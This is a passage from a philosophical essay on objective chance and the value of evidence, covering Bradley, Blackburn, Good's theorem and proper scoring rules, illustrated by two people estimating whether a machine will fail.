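Richard Bradley, in *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, argues that rival estimates aim at something other than the outcome or a physical quantity. He begins with two weather forecasters who put the probability of rain at 0.9 and 0.8. If each were only reporting a degree of belief, the numbers would describe two different people and could not be rival measures of anything. He concludes that both forecasters must be trying to measure the same thing, which can't be either one's degree of belief.

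He then asks what this object would have to be like. It can't vary from person to person, or there would be one chance of rain for you and another for me. Adapting an idea of Christian List and Marcus Pivato, he requires that the chances at a given time stay the same when someone takes into account any truth about the world up to that time. If Y is such a truth, then

Ch(failure | Y) = Ch(failure)

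Ann's 10% doesn't meet this condition, because adding a true report of the test changes it to 31%. Ben's 31% doesn't meet it either, unless adding the rest of the machine's history would leave it unchanged.

Bradley has other requirements as well. An account of chance should make sense of the claims that people actually make, including claims about single events. It should explain why chances obey the laws of probability, and why they should guide belief and action. He argues that each familiar candidate fails at least one of these tests:

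- Frequencies don't depend on what anyone knows, but they leave out single events, as von Mises accepted.
- Propensities apply to single events but don't behave like probabilities. A flying stone may have a tendency to shatter a window, whereas a shattered window has no tendency to make someone have thrown a stone a moment earlier. Yet it makes sense to ask how probable it is, given the broken window, that someone threw one. This is known as Humphreys' paradox.
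- Ordinary evidential probabilities can handle the window, but they change when someone learns more about the past.

A coin example also shows the trouble with propensities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin four times and the first three tosses land heads. Given that exactly three of the four tosses land heads, the last one must be tails, so its probability of landing heads is zero. But the coin's disposition to land heads is the same as before, because neither the coin nor the way of tossing it has changed.

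One sort of evidential probability does pass the test about the past, namely probability relative to evidence that includes the whole past. Bradley therefore proposes that the chance of an event at a given time is the credence a perfect reasoner would have if they had all the information knowable at that time. A fact is knowable, in his sense, if some physically feasible method of enquiry could establish it then. This includes, in principle, facts about the past but not the future results of random processes.

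This gives Ann and Ben a common target, but Ben is not guaranteed to be closer to it. Suppose his test gave a false alarm because the sensor was damp. The perfect reasoner would know about the damp as well as the test result, and her credence in failure might be only 8%. Ann would then be closer, even though Ben has all of Ann's relevant information and more.

A relationalist could accept almost all of this. Keynes could say that the perfect reasoner's credence is just one more relation between a proposition and some evidence. Bradley adds a reason to treat this body of evidence as special, which is that everyone should defer to someone who is better informed and reasons without error.

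He applies this to action with the example of Alma, a climber choosing between a direct route to a summit and a safer, longer one. Choosing the direct route would be evidence that she is in good health and so will probably succeed, but it would be foolish to choose it for that reason. The perfect reasoner already knows how healthy Alma is, so the reasoner's probabilities for the two routes reflect only what each choice would bring about.

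### Could two perfect reasoners disagree?

Bradley doesn't specify which rules of inference the perfect reasoner follows beyond those that keep her credences consistent, and he says his argument doesn't depend on the choice of rules. But the choice matters for Ann and Ben, because if permissivists are right that people may rationally start from different priors, two perfect reasoners could know everything knowable and still give different probabilities.

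The gap between the numbers depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose one perfect reasoner starts at Ben's 10% and another at Carla's 90%, and they agree about how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. Evidence only as strong as Ben's test would leave them where Ben and Carla ended up, at 31% and 97%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would bring them to about 99.1% and 99.99%. So the priors hardly matter if the machine's full history includes something decisive, such as a visible crack, but otherwise there are two targets that are far apart.

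Bradley accepts that all the accessible facts and valid rules together may not determine a single probability. In that case, the perfect reasoner's judgment should be imprecise, and the event has no precise chance. He also thinks some propositions may have no well-defined chance at all, such as the proposition that a free agent will act in one way rather than another.

Even if the target is a range rather than a single number, one estimate can still be more accurate than another if it is the only one within that range. For example, if full information supports any probability from 20% to 40%, only Ben's estimate falls within the range.

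### If the future is already settled

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the present state of the world allow only one future. If it is true, the machine is already bound to fail or bound not to. Mellor accepted that there would then be no propensities other than 1 and 0. The chance of failure would be 1 if the machine is going to fail and 0 if it isn't, so Ann and Ben would have no intermediate probability to aim at.

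This is awkward for anyone who identifies probability with propensity. Eagle points to classical statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motions of their molecules. It assigns probabilities between 0 and 1 even though the underlying theory of motion is deterministic. People also assign such probabilities to the outcomes of coin tosses, dice rolls and roulette spins without first settling whether determinism is true. Eagle thinks an account of probability has to explain why these calculations succeed, and can't simply dismiss the numbers as unreal.

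Bradley can allow chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world, because his perfect reasoner doesn't know the laws of nature. He argues that nobody can know them, since they cover future events that are physically out of reach. Determinism implies that only one future is possible, but not that the perfect reasoner knows which one.

This probably leaves too little room for numbers like Ann's and Ben's. Someone who knew the entire past and made no mistakes would have excellent evidence about the laws. If she were 95% confident in laws under which the machine's present state leads to failure, her credence in failure would have to be at least 95%. Her credence would stay well away from 0 and 1 only if her knowledge were limited. Bradley says that different sciences may use different limits. An engineer could include everything that an inspection before the start might reveal, but leave out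 the position of every molecule. But then the target depends on what the engineer decides to include, much as a frequency depends on the choice of reference class.

Lewis considered a similar substitute for chance in a deterministic world. He called it "counterfeit chance", a credence that further feasible investigation would not change. He thought it had no place in fundamental physics because it depends on what counts as feasible, but that it was good enough for gamblers who believe in determinism to use in conversation.

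### Which probability should guide action?

Beebee and Papineau think that Lewis undervalued such probabilities. They imagine Elspeth, a convinced determinist, who has tested many coins of a certain make and has overwhelming evidence that they land heads with probability 90%. In the example, determinism is true, so the chance of heads on the next toss is either 0 or 1. But Elspeth should clearly give heads a credence of 90%. According to their relative principle, the correct credence to act on is the probability of the outcome relative to what the agent knows about the situation. This probability is objective because it is a fact about coins of this make and would be true even if Elspeth had never heard of them. Her knowledge only determines which of many such facts applies to her.

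Beebee and Papineau defend this by comparing two bets. One person has a printing device that is either an A or a B, but she doesn't know which. The other, Dorinda, has a device that she knows has exactly a 50% chance of printing "heads". Each stakes £1 and will get £3 back if her device prints "heads", so each can expect £1.50 back on average. Neither bet is better, although only Dorinda is acting on a chance. One might object that the first person's device may be a B, in which case its chance of printing "heads" gives her an expected return of only 60p. They answer that Dorinda's device may be about to print "tails", in which case she will get nothing.

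An earlier chance cannot always replace the present one, either. Suppose the unknown device has already printed "heads" twice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is an A is now 16/17, and the probability of "heads" next time is 13/17, or about 76%. That is the right number to bet on, but the chance has never been 76%. It was 50% before the factory machine made the device, and it has been either 20% or 80% ever since.

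For Ann and Ben, the relative principle gives a result close to Keynes's view. If the prior and the test's error rates reflect real regularities among machines, the correct credence to act on is 10% for Ann and 31% for Ben. Unlike Keynes's probabilities, these come from regularities in the world rather than from logic.

The principle's implications are much less clear if the machine is unlike any other. Beebee and Papineau describe a black box that makes coins. Someone who knows nothing else about the box has to say how confident she is that its next coin will land heads. They say that no credence is correct for her, because there is no law about coin-making boxes in general. If the same is true of the new machine, there is no correct value for the initial 10% to match, and Ben's 31% has the same problem because he calculated it from the 10%. This problem is likely to arise for any unrepeatable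 event, which is where the relative principle would be most useful.

### Better estimates without chances

Simon Blackburn tried to explain how one estimate can be better than another without any target in the world. In *Opinions and Chances* (1980), he built on Ramsey's idea that someone who judges a chance is expressing a degree of confidence, not describing a physical quantity. Blackburn argued that she can still earn the right to say that she may be mistaken, or that someone else's opinion is better than hers. When Ann wonders whether 10% is wrong, she is wondering whether an improvement in her position, such as more information, would change her estimate. Seeing the test result would be an improvement by her own standards, so she can call Ben's 31% better without supposing that there is some quantity it is closer to.

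If Blackburn is right, Bradley's argument about the forecasters fails at its first step. The forecasters don't have to be measuring the same object for their credences to conflict in the way expressivists describe, or for each to admit that the other may be better placed.

But Blackburn's approach supports weaker comparisons than a single correct probability would. It can rank Ben's position above Ann's, but it can't measure how far either number is from being right. The ranking also depends on shared standards. Ann and Ben agree about what counts as an improvement, but Carla sees nothing wrong with her arbitrary prior, and there may be no neutral standard for correcting her. Later improvements may also reverse the effect of earlier ones. If Ben's sensor was damp, learning this will move his estimate back towards Ann's, even though he was better informed than she was.

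### Do single events have probabilities at all?

Some frequentists think an unrepeatable event has no probability to estimate. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, revives von Mises's view in a modified form. He holds that numerical probabilities exist only for events that are or can be repeated in similar conditions, and whose frequencies stabilize as the trials continue. He requires only a series long enough to give the frequency to the required precision, rather than von Mises's infinite sequences. His main evidence is that scientists always check a probability by measuring a frequency, even when they have calculated it from quantum mechanics. When people discuss how probable it is that a particular person will do something, Vervoort would prefer them to speak of "likelihood", in an everyday sense that need not obey the strict rules of probability.

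Defenders of single-case probability can reply that the way scientists check a quantity doesn't settle what the quantity is. Bradley says people infer the chances of particular events from frequencies, which is different from saying that the chances are frequencies. Ben also has good reason to make his numbers obey the rules of probability, even if he calls them "likelihoods". If he gave failure 31% and success 80%, and was willing to bet accordingly, someone could sell him a bet paying £1 on each outcome for a total of £1.11. Exactly one bet would pay out, so he would lose 11p whatever happened.

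It is also unclear whether Ann and Ben's machine is an event that "can be" repeated. Engineers could build a thousand copies and start them all. If the copies matched in every detail and the world was deterministic, either all of them would fail or none would. If they matched only in their design, some might fail and others not, but someone would have to decide which features the copies must share. Vervoort proposes specifying the conditions of a trial more carefully by separating the object from its environment, and argues that this solves several classic problems. It isn't obvious that this would settle how closely the copies have to resemble a machine that is the first of its kind.

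Eagle raises another objection to single-case probability. He argues that propensities can't replace frequencies, though he thinks frequencies fail too. If a propensity belongs to a type of set-up, the reference class problem comes back, because the machine belongs to many types. If it belongs to the complete state of the world when the machine starts, earlier machines provide no guide to this one, because no two start in the same state of the world.

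Eagle also argues that single-case propensities are too loosely connected to what happens. Two worlds could have the same history of successes and failures but different propensities. He therefore sees no reason why knowing a propensity should tell anyone what to expect, and Lewis had made the same complaint. Calling the unknown property a "propensity" doesn't help, just as saying that a drug has a "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain why it makes people sleep. Eagle grants that Mellor avoids many of these objections by making propensities depend on other physical features, but he can't see how a single trial could display a whole distribution of probabilities.

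In *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, Khawaja (2022) defends the link between propensity and expectation. Suppose a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on each toss, and one person's credence in heads is 50% while another's is 80%. The chance that between 45% and 55% of 1,000 independent tosses will land heads is more than 99.8%. The first person will expect this and very probably be right, while the second will expect about 800 heads and almost certainly be wrong. Khawaja also argues that, under any proper scoring rule, expected accuracy weighted by the chances is best for someone whose credences equal the chances.

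In both arguments, the reason to follow chances is that doing so has a high chance of success, or does best on a chance-weighted average. Someone who doubts that chances should guide belief may not be persuaded, and Khawaja acknowledges that the reasoning may look circular. Still, it shows that propensities have a stable place in a consistent set of beliefs, which is more than Eagle allows.

The argument about 1,000 tosses applies directly only to repeatable events. Khawaja extends it to single events with the example of the Democrats holding the United States Senate in 2024. The outcome presumably depended on a vast number of microscopic events of kinds that happen repeatedly. If people should match their credences to the chances of those microscopic events, they should also match them to the chance of any combination that amounts to a Democratic hold. He concedes that the argument would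 be harder to apply to an event with no such connection to repeatable ones.

The machine's failure could have a chance for the same reason, if the microscopic events leading to it are random, though nobody could calculate that chance in this way. Ann and Ben would then both be estimating the same chance, but they would have no direct way to measure how far off either of them was.

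## Why should the estimate based on more evidence be the more accurate one?

Anyone deciding how far to stand from the machine would surely prefer Ben's 31% to Ann's 10%, because Ben has seen the test result. In 1957 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that relationalists cannot explain this preference. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells his example of a gambler considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given this and many other relevant facts. A sensible gambler would use the second. But on Keynes's theory both probability statements, like Ann's and Ben's, are true simply because of what the propositions mean, so it is hard to see how one could be better than the other.

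According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, Ayer thought that saying people who use all the available evidence are more likely to be right does not answer the question. It only assigns a certain probability to another hypothesis, that such people are more often right. On Keynes's theory that probability must also be relative to some evidence, so the same question arises again. Ayer concluded that the logical interpretation of probability was wrong, and he still thought so in the 1970s, after J. L. Mackie had tried to rebut him.

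### Weight and total evidence

Keynes saw this difficulty. He distinguished the size of a probability from its weight, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind it. Suppose Ben runs the test a second time and the result is negative. If the two tests err independently, their likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel out, and his probability of failure goes back to 10%, the same as Ann's but with more weight. Keynes asked whether someone choosing what to do should prefer the weightier of two equal probabilities, and he called the question "highly perplexing", as Torsell reports. He thought the completeness of the evidence mattered, but he doubted that the question was fully settled by Bernoulli's maxim that we should use all the information we have and Locke's that we should get all we can. Weight can't make Ben's second estimate more accurate than Ann's, because equal estimates always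 get equal scores.

Carnap's requirement of total evidence turns Bernoulli's maxim into a rule, and Ayer asked why anyone should follow it. Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes answered that the laws of probability already require it. If Ben is certain that the result was positive, his credence in failure must equal his credence in failure given a positive result. If he also accepts the test's error rates and the prior, he can't keep his credence in failure at 10% without contradicting himself.

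In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz (2025) finds this answer insufficient. People don't have everything they know in mind at once, so they estimate from the few relevant facts they recall. The laws of probability don't require them to recall more, and don't stop them from dealing with an unwelcome fact by becoming less certain of it. The answer also gives Ann no reason to want a test result she hasn't seen.

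### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave a different answer in a three-page note of 1967. He proved that someone who can look at new evidence for free, and then choose what to do, never has a lower expected utility than someone who has to choose without it. (Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for the person choosing.)

Suppose a failure would do £100,000 of damage, and the engineers can prevent all of it with a shield that costs £15,000. The table shows how much each possible test result contributes to the expected cost of each choice, in thousands of pounds. Each entry is the probability of the result multiplied by the expected cost of the choice if that result occurs.

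| Choice | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Shield | 3.9 | 11.1 | 15.0 |

Without the test, the engineers have to choose a whole row, and the cheaper row is the one without the shield, at an expected cost of £10,000. With the test, they can choose the cheaper entry in each column by building the shield only if the result is positive. This reduces their expected cost to £3,900 + £2,000 = £5,900.

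Good's proof is the same argument in general form. Let f(j, k) be what result k contributes to the expected utility of act j. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act for each result, and the right side is that of choosing one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has looked can still choose the same act whatever the result. The two sides are equal only if one act is best for every result. If the shield cost £40,000, for example, it wouldn't be worth building even after a positive result, when the expected damage is about £31,000, so the test would make no difference to this decision.

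This seems to answer a different question from Ayer's, which was about evidence the gambler already has. Good replied that a person's existing evidence is like a written record. Consulting the record is itself an observation, so if it takes almost no effort, by the theorem the person should keep consulting it until there is nothing left to read. Graves (1989) thought it better to separate acquiring information from using it, because deciding whether to acquire it involves beliefs about one's own future that deciding whether to use it does not.

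Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the idea before Good, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey plotted the expected benefit of the best available act against the probability of an unknown proposition. The curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. If evidence will move a person to one of two probabilities, her expected benefit, averaged over the two outcomes, lies on the straight line between those points. The height of the line above the curve at her current probability is her expected gain from the evidence.

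The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, after a year in Cambridge. Torsell illustrates it with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%, and on average the coins in the bag are fair. Suppose a gambler bets £1 at even odds on each of 1,000 tosses, 400 with red coins and 600 with blue, and the results match these rates exactly. If she can't see the colours, she has no reason to prefer heads to tails, and she breaks even by always betting on heads. If she can see them, she bets on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones, and wins £480.

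This argument assumes that frequencies match probabilities, and Hosiasson was not satisfied with it. She gave a second version, in which someone with more information has a larger sum of *expected* gains, whether or not the bets turn out as expected. Only the second kind of argument can apply to a machine that engineers will start once.

### From better decisions to more accurate estimates

The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that Good's proof covers only practical actions. Schurz replied that making a prediction is also an action, and that a measure of its accuracy can serve as its utility. A forecaster chooses a number between 0 and 1, just as the engineers choose whether to build a shield. If accuracy is measured with a proper scoring rule, the best number to choose after each result is the credence that Bayes' rule gives.

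The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result of this kind, proved by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, about plans for responding to evidence. They count a plan as available only if it gives the same credences in any two situations where the person would have the same evidence. Under a proper scoring rule, the available plans with the highest expected accuracy, calculated from the person's own prior, are the ones that follow Bayes' rule. Keeping 10% whatever the test shows is an available plan that doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so by the prior that Ann and Ben share, it must have lower expected accuracy than Ben's plan.

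Greaves and Wallace built on techniques from Graham Oddie's *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997). Oddie begins by asking why anyone should run an experiment that might upset the credences she favours. In *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning* (2010), Myrvold shows that the expected epistemic value of free learning can't be negative if the measure of value meets a stability requirement, which he defends.

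For Ann and Ben there are four cases:

| What happens | Probability | Ann's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, machine fails | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.479 |
| Negative test, machine fails | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.947 |
| Positive test, machine works | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| Negative test, machine works | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Weighting the scores by their probabilities gives Ann an expected score of 0.090 before the test and Ben one of 0.075. The logarithmic score ranks them the same way, with Ann expecting 0.325 for herself and 0.252 for Ben. Even plain distance, which is not a proper score, gives this ranking provided that both state their real credences. The expected distances are then 0.18 for Ann and 0.15 for Ben.

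There is a simple formula for how much more accurate Ben can expect to be. Let p be the probability of failure before the test and q Ben's probability after it. Ann's expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Ben's will be q(1 − q) once he knows the result, so before the test it is the average of q(1 − q) over the possible results. The average of q is p, as it was when Ben had the test report in a sealed envelope. If E stands for an average weighted by the shared prior, then

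p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p² = Var(q)

The gain in expected accuracy is therefore the variance of Ben's possible estimates, which measures how widely they spread around 10%. Here it is 0.26 × (0.308 − 0.1)² + 0.74 × (0.027 − 0.1)², or about 0.015. A test that never erred would always move Ben's estimate to 0 or 1, giving him a perfect score and a gain of 0.09. The actual test achieves about a sixth of that gain.

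The variance is above zero whenever the test might change Ben's estimate at all, so the test can improve his expected score even when it can't save any money. If the shield costs £40,000, for example, the engineers can't save anything by running the test, but Ben's expected score still improves by 0.015.

Ben's estimate could still end up further from the outcome than Ann's, with probability 0.20, either because the machine works after a positive test (0.18) or because it fails after a negative one (0.02). After seeing a positive result, Ben puts the probability that the machine will work at 69%. Ann's estimate will be closer if it does, so Ben should think that hers will probably be closer. He still expects a better score than hers, because his will be better by 0.33 if the machine fails and worse by only 0.08 if it works.

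This complicates the reply that Ayer rejected. Before the test, Ben's estimate has an 80% probability of being the closer one. After the positive result he got, that probability is only 31%. His estimate has the better expected accuracy in both cases, but after the result it is no longer more likely to be the closer one.

### When Ben starts from a different prior

The calculation so far assumes that Ann and Ben share a prior. Suppose instead that Ben started at 50%. The same test now moves him to 80% if it is positive and 20% if it is negative. By Ann's prior, his expected Brier score is 0.16, much worse than her 0.09, although he has more evidence than she does.

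The next table gives the expected scores as calculated by three people with different priors. All three accept the test's error rates.

| Prior used in the calculation | Ann (10%, no test) | Ben (started at 10%) | Ben (started at 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.160 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.410 | 0.296 | 0.160 |

The last column doesn't change, because the test is right 80% of the time whether or not the machine would fail. Ben's estimate is off by 20 points when the test is right and by 80 points when it is wrong. Anyone whose prior is above about 19% expects this Ben to be more accurate than Ann, and anyone whose prior is lower expects the opposite. If Ben instead shares Ann's prior, everyone with a prior above about 4% expects him to be more accurate than Ann. Someone with a prior of 1% does not, because she thinks a positive result is nearly always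 a false alarm.

Skyrms states a condition for a person to regard a coming change in her beliefs as learning. Her present probability for something, given that her later probability for it will be x, should also be x. Ann can apply the same condition to Ben's estimate. If he started at 10%, she should give failure a probability of 31% on learning that his estimate is 31%, so she can adopt his number. If he started at 50%, she should still give failure only 31% on learning that his estimate is 80%, because all she has learned is that the test was positive.

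So Ann can have good reason to want Ben's evidence but no reason to adopt his estimate. If she knows his prior, she can work out the test result from his estimate and apply it to her own prior, which brings her expected score back to 0.075. A small difference in priors matters less. Calculated from Ann's prior, Ben's estimate still has a better expected score than hers if his prior was anywhere from 2% to 22%.

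### Evidence that costs too much or misleads

Good's theorem assumes that gathering the evidence costs nothing. The test saves the engineers £4,100 on average, so they should not run it if it costs £5,000. Skyrms points out that the proof also assumes the experiment doesn't affect what it is supposed to reveal. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and lights it to check that it is dry. Starting the machine to find out whether it will fail would be a similar mistake.

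People also have to interpret the evidence correctly, and to expect that they will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has no reason to want the experiment. If Ben always reads the gauge backwards, his expected score, calculated from the shared prior, is 0.154, far worse than Ann's. But if he misreads it at random and makes no allowance for this, his expected score is still better than Ann's as long as he misreads it less than about 19% of the time.

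Being unsure of the evidence is less harmful than misreading it. If poor light leaves Ben 90% confident that the gauge shows a positive result, he can average his estimates for a positive and a negative result, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, which gives 28%. Graves proved that Good's theorem still holds when people learn this way.

Selective reporting can make true evidence worthless. Suppose the seller of the machine repeats the test until it comes out negative and then reports only that result. The seller would eventually get a negative result whether or not the machine was sound, so the report should leave Ben at 10%. If he treats it as the result of a single test, he moves to 2.7%, and his expected score is 0.095, slightly worse than Ann's. The theorem still holds, because Ben used the wrong error rates. His evidence is that the seller *reported* a negative result, and he should ask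 how probable that report was if the machine was sound and if it wasn't. But he can only do this if he knows or suspects how the seller chose what to report.

### When people cannot tell what their evidence is

Even listing one's evidence can be hard. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, considers someone estimating the probability that Jones will live at least fifteen more years. If she knows Jones personally, she may know too much about him to list it all as Carnap's rule requires.

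A more serious problem is that extra evidence can make an estimate less accurate if people can be wrong or uncertain about what their evidence is. Suppose a machine will fail if and only if the hand of a dial stops at an even number. The dial is numbered like a clock face, and the hand is equally likely to stop at each of the twelve numbers, so the prior probability of failure is 50%. Ben glances at the dial from across the room and learns only that the hand is within one place of its actual position. If it is at 6, he learns that it is at 5, 6 or 7. Two of these numbers are odd, so by Bayes' rule his credence in failure falls to 1/3, although the machine will fail. If the hand is at 7, he learns that it is at 6, 7 or 8, and his credence rises to 2/3, although the machine will work. Wherever the hand is, the glance leaves him with a Brier score of 0.44, which is worse than the 0.25 he would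 have had without looking.

If Ben knew that his evidence was exactly "5, 6 or 7", he could infer that the hand was at 6. The example therefore works only if he can't tell precisely what he has learned. Some philosophers think this often happens in perception, and others deny that it can happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Schoenfield has shown that the plan with the best expected accuracy in such cases is to update on the fact that one received certain evidence, which may be more informative than the evidence itself. Under this plan, Ben would conclude from having received "5, 6 or 7" that the hand is at 6. J. Dmitri Gallow objects that such a plan isn't really available to someone whose evidence doesn't establish what that evidence is.

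The theorem also assumes that people should maximize expected utility. Lara Buchak defends a rival theory that lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow show that people who weigh accuracy this way are sometimes required to refuse free evidence. Such people might reasonably prefer to avoid the small risk that the evidence will badly mislead them.

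### Can a relationalist accept the theorem?

A relationalist can restate Good's result, even though his proof uses a person's credences and Keynes's probabilities are not credences. Relative to the information Ann and Ben share, following the test has an expected Brier score of 0.075, and ignoring it has an expected score of 0.090. These are claims about what a body of evidence supports, so they fit Keynes's theory.

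Ayer could correctly object that they are just two more relational truths, and that other evidence would give a different ranking. In the earlier example, Bradley's perfect reasoner knew that the sensor was damp and gave failure a probability of 8%. Relative to what she knows, Ann's expected score is 0.074 and Ben's is 0.125.

Suppose Ann doubts whether she should use all her evidence. She begins with only part of it and, following Good's comparison, treats the rest as a written record she can consult. Relative to the part she begins with, consulting the rest can't lower her expected accuracy, and it raises it if the rest might change her estimate. This is true whichever part she begins with, so each smaller body of evidence supports moving to a larger one, and Ann doesn't have to assume that total evidence is special. Ayer's regress therefore loses much of its force, at least for people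 who keep to one set of priors and avoid the problems of misreading and hidden evidence.

The remaining assumption is that people should do whatever has the best expected result. This principle of rational choice doesn't follow from any facts about what evidence supports. Hosiasson accepted that her answer was epistemological "only from a pragmatistic point of view". According to Good, the main value of his note might be to connect Carnap's rule with the principle of maximizing expected utility. He said "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science" had overlooked this connection when they discussed Ayer's paper.

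A relationalist can reasonably say that logic was never supposed to supply this principle. Ordinary logic doesn't tell people which arguments to use either. That seldom matters, because adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid, and correct reasoning from only some of the truths a person knows won't lead to a false conclusion. But although Ann's premises are all true, adding another truth changes the probability they support. A theory of probability therefore needs a rule about which premises to use, and relationalists have to add one. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle 2023) does so by treating the overall support for a hypothesis as its probability given the total evidence. This doesn't settle whether the relevant total evidence is Ann's or Ben's.

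Frederick Benenson's version of Keynes's theory does settle this. As Peden explains, Benenson thought that probability statements should usually refer to everything relevant that humanity could in principle find out at the time. Ann and Ben would then be estimating the same relation, each from part of the evidence. This gives a relationalist a common target, but it is little use for a new kind of machine, because Benenson's probabilities are frequencies in samples. If there are no records of similar machines, there is no probability for Ann and Ben to estimate.

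Good's theorem compares estimates by their distance from the outcome, so it doesn't supply a common target of this kind. A relationalist doesn't deny that one estimate can turn out closer to the outcome than another. The theorem also weights the possible outcomes by somebody's prior. If Keynes is right that the shared information supports failure to exactly one degree, there is one correct prior, and Ben's advantage in expected accuracy is as objective as that degree of support. If permissivists are right, a person whose prior is 1% may be just as rational as Ann and Ben. She would want to see the test result herself, and she can accept every step of Good's proof, but she can still expect Ann's estimate to be more accurate than Ben's.

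## Can a single outcome show whose estimate was better?

Before the machine starts, people with different priors can reasonably disagree about whether Ann's estimate or Ben's will be more accurate. Once it has run, they no longer can, because the higher estimate scores better if the machine failed and the lower one scores better if it didn't. This holds under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which people get their best expected score only by reporting their real credence.

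The proof uses only that definition. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10% and another gives it 1%. Let A be the amount by which the 10% forecaster's score is better if the event happens, and B the amount by which the 1% forecaster's score is better if it doesn't. Either amount might still turn out to be negative. Someone whose credence is 10% must expect to do better by announcing 10% than by announcing 1%, so

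0.10 × A > 0.90 × B

Someone whose credence is 1% must expect the opposite, so

0.99 × B > 0.01 × A

The second line means that B is greater than A/99. Putting this into the first line gives 0.10 × A > 0.009 × A, which is possible only if A is positive. B is then positive too. The same steps work for any two different numbers.

The two lines also show that A must be between 9 and 99 times B. It is about 17 times B on the Brier score and 24 times B on the logarithmic score, so the choice of rule affects how much a win is worth but never who wins. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a proper score designed for earthquake forecasters, which gives the same ranking as the others. Each forecaster loses a share of her normal payment equal to the probability she gave, and if an earthquake happens she also loses a sum based on the logarithm of that probability. Raising a forecast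 from one in a million to one in ten costs her almost a tenth of her payment in a year without an earthquake, but greatly reduces her loss if there is one.

With three or more possible outcomes, the ranking of two estimates can depend on which score is used. In an example of MacKay's, Brazil beats Ghana at football. One person gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second person gave the win a higher probability and so has the better logarithmic score (0.60 against 0.69), but the first has the better Brier score (0.19 against 0.20) because his error was spread over two outcomes. Experts who divide the future of AI into several scenarios could therefore get different rankings from different scores, which can't happen if the question is only whether there will be a catastrophe.

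### How much does a win prove?

If the two numbers are rival claims about the chance of an event, the outcome is evidence for one over the other. If the event doesn't happen, the 1% forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the 10% forecaster gave it 0.90, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1 in favour of the 1% forecaster. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 10 to 1 in favour of the 10% forecaster.

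If someone initially thought the two forecasters were equally likely to be right, she would become 52% confident in the 1% forecaster if the event did not happen, and 91% confident in the 10% forecaster if it did. But she would initially give the event only a 5.5% chance, so the outcome will very probably change her view only slightly. Even if the true chance is 10%, the 1% forecaster has a 90% chance of getting the better score.

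A ratio of 10 to 1 is fairly strong evidence, but prior confidence can outweigh it. Someone who had been 95% confident in the 1% forecaster would still favour that forecaster by about 2 to 1 after the event happened. The ratio also doesn't reflect how people arrived at their numbers. If Ann and Ben's machine fails, the outcome favours Carla's 97% over Ben's 31% by about 3 to 1, even though Carla had no reason for the prior she started from. Anyone who knew this would have trusted her number so little beforehand that a factor of three would make little difference.

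Stronger evidence takes many events. Suppose the forecasters give 1% and 10% to every event in a series, the events are independent and equally probable, and one of the forecasters is right about the rate. Likelihood ratios from independent events multiply, so their logarithms add up. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the total has to reach ln 20, which is 3.00. If the true rate is 10%, the average contribution of each event in favour of the 10% forecaster is

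0.10 × ln 10 − 0.90 × ln 1.1 = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144

and 3.00 ÷ 0.144 is about 21 events. If the true rate is 1%, the average contribution in favour of the 1% forecaster is

0.99 × ln 1.1 − 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071

and it takes about 42 events.

Individual series vary widely around these averages. After 21 events with a true rate of 10%, there is only a 35% probability that the odds have passed 20 to 1. There is an 11% probability that none of the events has happened, in which case the odds favour the wrong forecaster by 7 to 1. The averages are higher for rarer events, rising to about 210 and 440 events if the rival estimates are 0.1% and 1%.

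An unrepeatable event contributes one term to this sum. The other terms have to come from different events, and someone must decide which events are similar enough to count, which brings back the reference class problem. For a relationalist like Keynes, moreover, the outcome has no bearing on what Ann's information supported, so it is at most evidence about the assumptions behind an estimate, such as the error rates of Ben's test.

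### Luck and skill over many questions

People often judge forecasters by their results on other questions, and MacKay calculates how many questions this takes. His department at the University of York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, in which everyone states probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each match. His analysis uses yes-or-no questions for simplicity. If p is the true probability of an event, q is the forecast, and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the Brier score can be written as

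(q − X)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p)

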